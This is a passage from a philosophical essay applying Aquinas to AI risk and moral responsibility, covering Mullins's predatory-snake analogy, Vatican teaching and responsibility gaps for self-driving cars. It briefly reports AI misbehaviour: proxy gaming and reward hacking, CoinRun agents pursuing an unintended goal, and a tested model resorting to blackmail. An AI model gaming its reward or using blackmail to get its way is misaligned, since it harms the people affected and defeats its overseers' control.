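Mullins, who teaches at the University of Notre Dame Australia, agrees that machines will never have a will, but he thinks they could still threaten humanity. His title refers to Skynet, the AI that makes war on humans in the *Terminator* films. To show that a Skynet would not need reason, he imagines a guided tour of a planet where snakes have killed every human.

The snakes have no natural predators, and they have evolved abilities that biologists have observed separately in other animals. They live in hierarchical nests, where the younger snakes work and the females guard the eggs. They make lizards and insects build their burrows and later eat them. They post lookouts and can recognize particular people. When they hunt, some flush out the prey while others lie in ambush. The last human survivors hid in caves with a single entrance, but the snakes were too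 well organized for them.

None of this requires an intellect. In Aquinas's terms, the snakes act from sense appetite, which moves animals toward what their senses present as good and away from what hurts them. Mullins sees no philosophical obstacle to a machine that works similarly, with sensors in place of the snakes' senses and machine-learning algorithms in place of the brain changes through which an animal forms habits and learns what to fear. He concludes that a machine would be dangerous once its learning and decision-making matched a predatory animal's, which is a much lower threshold than human reason.

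The comparison is imperfect by Thomist standards, because a snake's hunger is its own and food is good for the snake, whereas a machine can only imitate an appetite. But an imitation is enough for Mullins's purpose, since a homing missile can catch an aircraft without having an appetite.

The story also doesn't explain why a machine would come to prey on people. The snakes' ancestors already hunted, but no company is trying to breed a predator. Mullins answers this only briefly, by pointing to problems already evident in AI systems, such as "proxy gaming" and "goal drift." Proxy gaming means scoring well on a stand-in for the real aim without achieving the aim itself, as in reward hacking. The story shows that a machine could be very dangerous without being rational, but we need evidence about real systems to judge how likely this is.

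### Why Mullins thinks machines cannot become rational

Mullins argues separately that rationality cannot emerge from matter. He relies on Aquinas's idea of participation, which holds that only God exists by his own nature and everything else exists by receiving a share of being from him. Mullins reasons that a person does not exist before conception and has departed after death, though the matter of the body remains, so the source of a person's life and reason must lie outside matter. He adds Aquinas's claim that understanding surpasses anything bodily, and that the lesser cannot produce the greater.

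On this account, human beings are rational because of what they are rather than what they can do, so a machine could not become rational by adding more items from a "ticklist of sophisticated behaviours." Mullins allows that the body takes part in every human act of understanding. He compares this to whistling, where a person's appreciation of the tune is distinct from the physical act of producing it.

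The argument from coming into and going out of existence would also show that a dog's soul cannot arise from matter, although Aquinas thinks it can. A dog does not exist before conception either, and its matter also remains after death. Dogs and stones receive their being from God too, so participation in being does not by itself separate rational things from the rest. The case therefore rests mainly on the claim that understanding surpasses the body, the same disputed premise Aquinas relied on when he argued that parents cannot produce an intellect.

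Mullins's warning doesn't depend on this argument. If a machine can be as dangerous as the snakes without being rational, it can be that dangerous whether or not some later machine could become rational. But if Mullins is right, the argument adds a reason not to wait for a machine to become rational before worrying, because none ever will.

### Just makers and skilled makers

Mullins thinks the best safeguard is to cultivate justice in AI developers and in the people who make policy and decisions about AI. By justice he means a virtue of the will that leads a person to treat others with care and respect in every choice. He wants monitoring and legislation to support this, but he relies mainly on virtuous development rather than on safeguards within the program. He thinks a rule such as Isaac Asimov's, that a robot must not harm a human being, is not enough, because "harm" includes intangible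 things. He says that only a programmer who appreciates human fulfillment in truth and love could encode the common good, and that an AI cannot supply what its programmer lacks.

"Encode" suggests more control than developers have, since nobody writes a trained model's aims into it line by line. If a saint had trained the CoinRun agents, they would still have run past the coin, because their weights depended on the levels and the reward, not on the trainer's character. Anthropic's researchers were trying to improve a model's conduct, and it still sometimes resorted to blackmail in their tests.

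Aquinas's account of craftsmanship helps explain what justice can and cannot do here. In *The Summa Theologica* (1947 translation), he asks whether art is a virtue. By "art" he means skill in making things, which he defines as right reason about works to be made. One objection is that nobody can use a virtue badly, whereas a craftsman can use his art badly. Aquinas answers that art is a virtue only in a limited sense, because it makes a person able to do good work but doesn't make him use that ability well. When we praise someone as a craftsman, we are judging the quality of his work, whatever his motive. Similarly, a geometer's joy or anger makes no difference to his proof, as long as he demonstrates the truth.

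The craftsman also needs a good will to use his art well, and Aquinas says that justice inclines him to do his work faithfully. This supports Mullins because it means that skill in making does not ensure a good end. An engineer can build an excellent system for a terrible purpose, and the purpose does not make her a worse engineer.

But Aquinas also says there cannot be good use without the art. A kind surgeon who knows no anatomy will still kill patients. Developers have only partly mastered the art of giving a model the aim they want, so better intentions would not have prevented many of the failures researchers have found. Mullins's own examples, proxy gaming and goal drift, are mostly failures of this kind.

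Aquinas separates art, which concerns making, from prudence, which is right reason about how to act. Making changes outward matter, as in building or sawing, while an act such as willing remains in the person who does it. Prudence, unlike art, presupposes that a person desires the right ends. He therefore thinks that someone who errs on purpose is a better craftsman than someone who cannot help it, but that erring on purpose is worse in matters of prudence. A pianist who plays wrong notes to amuse a child may be a very good pianist. Similarly, researchers who deliberately train a model to misbehave in order to study it show more command of their art than a company whose model misbehaves unexpectedly.

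On this division, training a model is a matter of art, but deciding whether to train or release it is a matter of prudence. Mullins's remedy is much stronger for these decisions. A just developer who knew how often training goes wrong would test a model more thoroughly. If it failed, she would hold it back even if a competitor was about to release one, although being just would not give her the skill to fix her own.

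### What the Vatican says about responsibility

In the same question, Aquinas says that a knife or a saw does not, properly speaking, act. People act on it, because it has no dominion over its own actions. If the same is true of an AI system, somebody else has to answer for what the system does.

The Vatican takes this position in *Antiqua et nova* (January 2025). It holds that a human being is a moral agent, who acts freely and accepts the consequences, and a machine is not. People design AI systems and decide what to use them for. Responsibility starts with those who develop, produce, manage and oversee the systems, but it extends to users, who are "ultimately responsible for the power they have delegated." The document asks for accountability at each stage of a decision that involves AI, but admits that this is hard to achieve with deep neural networks, because people often cannot tell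 how a network reached its answer.

The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* says that AI systems may follow paths that humans cannot reconstruct but "ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them." It immediately adds that people may become less able to keep control as the systems learn more independently. Both statements can be true only if people can assign a goal without intending it, as the trainers of the CoinRun agents did. A summary in *AI and the Vatican* makes the stronger claim that AI carries out "the intentional ends assigned to it," which is often false of trained systems. The wording in *Antiqua et nova* is easier to defend, and it allows people to be responsible for ends they caused unintentionally.

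Leo XIV (2026), in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an address of October 30 to a Vatican meeting on AI, also treats machines as instruments and not persons. He quotes his encyclical of May 2026, *Magnifica Humanitas*, which says that AIs have no body, do not experience joy or pain, and do not know from within what responsibility means. He also cites the encyclical when he says that people have a duty to guide, change and sometimes refuse the uses of AI. He says that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must always remain under effective, informed and responsible human control. Besides military examples, he describes how a person may be reduced to a piece of data when an authority puts them on a list of suspects or in a border-control database.

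Leo XIV calls machines instruments, but he does not conclude that they are safe. He says that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. This warning makes sense only if a machine without a will can do things its makers did not want. He is therefore much closer to Mullins than to Wang on the danger of AI.

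Leo differs from Mullins about what is most urgently missing. He thinks people already know many of the right ethical principles and now need institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice. He asks for common standards, independent oversight and clear accountability, so that others can examine and challenge decisions about AI and obtain a remedy for harm. This partly answers an earlier criticism by the ethicist Alexander Filipović (2025), who praised *Antiqua et nova* but found that it lacked a political perspective and did not explain how to get from ethics to design. Independent testers can catch an unintended aim that a well-meaning developer has missed, but they still need technical methods for finding it.

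Leo XIV also opposes giving AI systems rights or legal personality, because this could obscure human responsibility and leave injured people to confront a faceless entity. Legal personality does not always have that effect, since it often makes companies easier to sue. But a company has owners, managers and usually some money. An AI system with legal personality but none of these could shield the people who profit from it. His worry is therefore reasonable, although it is an objection to a badly designed law more than to legal personality itself.

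Benanti, a Franciscan and professor of moral philosophy who advises the Vatican on AI, takes a similar position in *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*. He says that AI must remain a tool and that the law must treat it as an object, never as a subject. He holds the developers, corporations and governments that create these systems responsible for them, and says technologists must not excuse themselves by citing the "black box," meaning the difficulty of seeing how a system works. He opposes developing superintelligence unless the public consents and there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and kept under control.

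His point about the black box is especially important for unintended aims. A developer who releases a system knowing that she cannot read its aim from the weights has chosen to expose other people to the risk of an unknown aim, even if she did not choose the aim itself.

Benanti is less convincing when he says that rights should belong only to those capable of duties and moral reflection, because infants are not yet capable of either. *Antiqua et nova* avoids this problem by saying that human dignity does not depend on what a person can do. A Thomist would add that an infant has a rational nature from the start. The case against rights for machines then depends on what machines are rather than on what they can do.

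### Two causes of one action

It is still hard to say who answers for a particular harm. Kirby and Danks (2024), in *Medieval theology has an old take on a new problem*, imagine a self-driving taxi that hits a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Its developers could not have predicted exactly what it would do. The taxi's code and sensor data determined its behavior, so it seems odd to blame the taxi. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when an action causes harm and nobody seems morally responsible for it.

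Medieval theologians faced a similar puzzle about how people can be responsible for their actions if an all-knowing God designed them. Kirby and Danks draw on the answer that the intellect identifies possible actions and the will selects among them. On a rainy day, for instance, the intellect determines that a person should take an umbrella, and the will selects the red one over the blue one. The more options the intellect leaves open, the more responsible the person is for the choice.

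Kirby and Danks suggest that developers supply something like an AI system's intellect, while the system's responses to its surroundings are like a will. Suppose a self-driving taxi has an accident at a crosswalk. The developers are responsible if they wrote explicit rules for crosswalks, but if the crosswalk was painted in an unusual way and the taxi did something unexpected, the taxi is responsible. Kirby and Danks disagree about what should follow from that.

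Aquinas would reject the comparison, because an unexpected response is not a free choice. The taxi has no will, even when an unusual crosswalk gives it a new input. The proposal would also reward carelessness, because a company could shift the blame for more accidents onto its taxi by preparing it for fewer situations.

A different medieval debate offers a better model. Theologians believed that God creates all things and keeps them in existence. *God's General Concurrence with Secondary Causes* describes the problem this raised, which is how created causes fit in with God's own activity in the ordinary course of nature. Some Muslim theologians held that when fire heats water, God alone does the heating. Durand of Saint-Pourçain, a Dominican who died in 1334, held that God creates and preserves the fire, but the fire heats the water by itself. Most medieval Christian thinkers, including Aquinas,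 held that God and the fire both act. In the *Summa contra gentiles*, Aquinas explains that the whole effect, not just a part of it, comes from each of them in a different way, as it does from a craftsman and his tool.

An AI company looks more like God as Durand described him, since it makes a model and keeps it running but takes no part in most of what the model does. Aquinas's account is still more useful for thinking about responsibility, because it doesn't treat causes as shares of a fixed total. If a bank relies on an AI system to turn down Lucie's mortgage application, the refusal can come wholly from the bank and wholly from the company that trained the system, so the bank's responsibility doesn't automatically reduce the company's. A court may have to divide the damages between them, but that is separate from deciding who did wrong.

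The theological model also shows why makers cannot shift the blame to their machines. Aquinas had to explain how God can be a cause of every action without being to blame for sin. He compares sin to a limp. The power of walking moves the leg, but the limp comes from the leg's crookedness. God is likewise a cause of the action, but the sin comes from the free will of a creature that turns away from him. A self-driving taxi has no free will that could be at fault, so any fault belongs to the people who built it, trained it or put it on the road.

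If the company tested its taxi widely and no reasonable tester would have thought of the crosswalk, the accident may be nobody's fault. The company could still owe the pedestrian compensation, just as many legal systems make a dog's owner pay for a bite he had no reason to expect.
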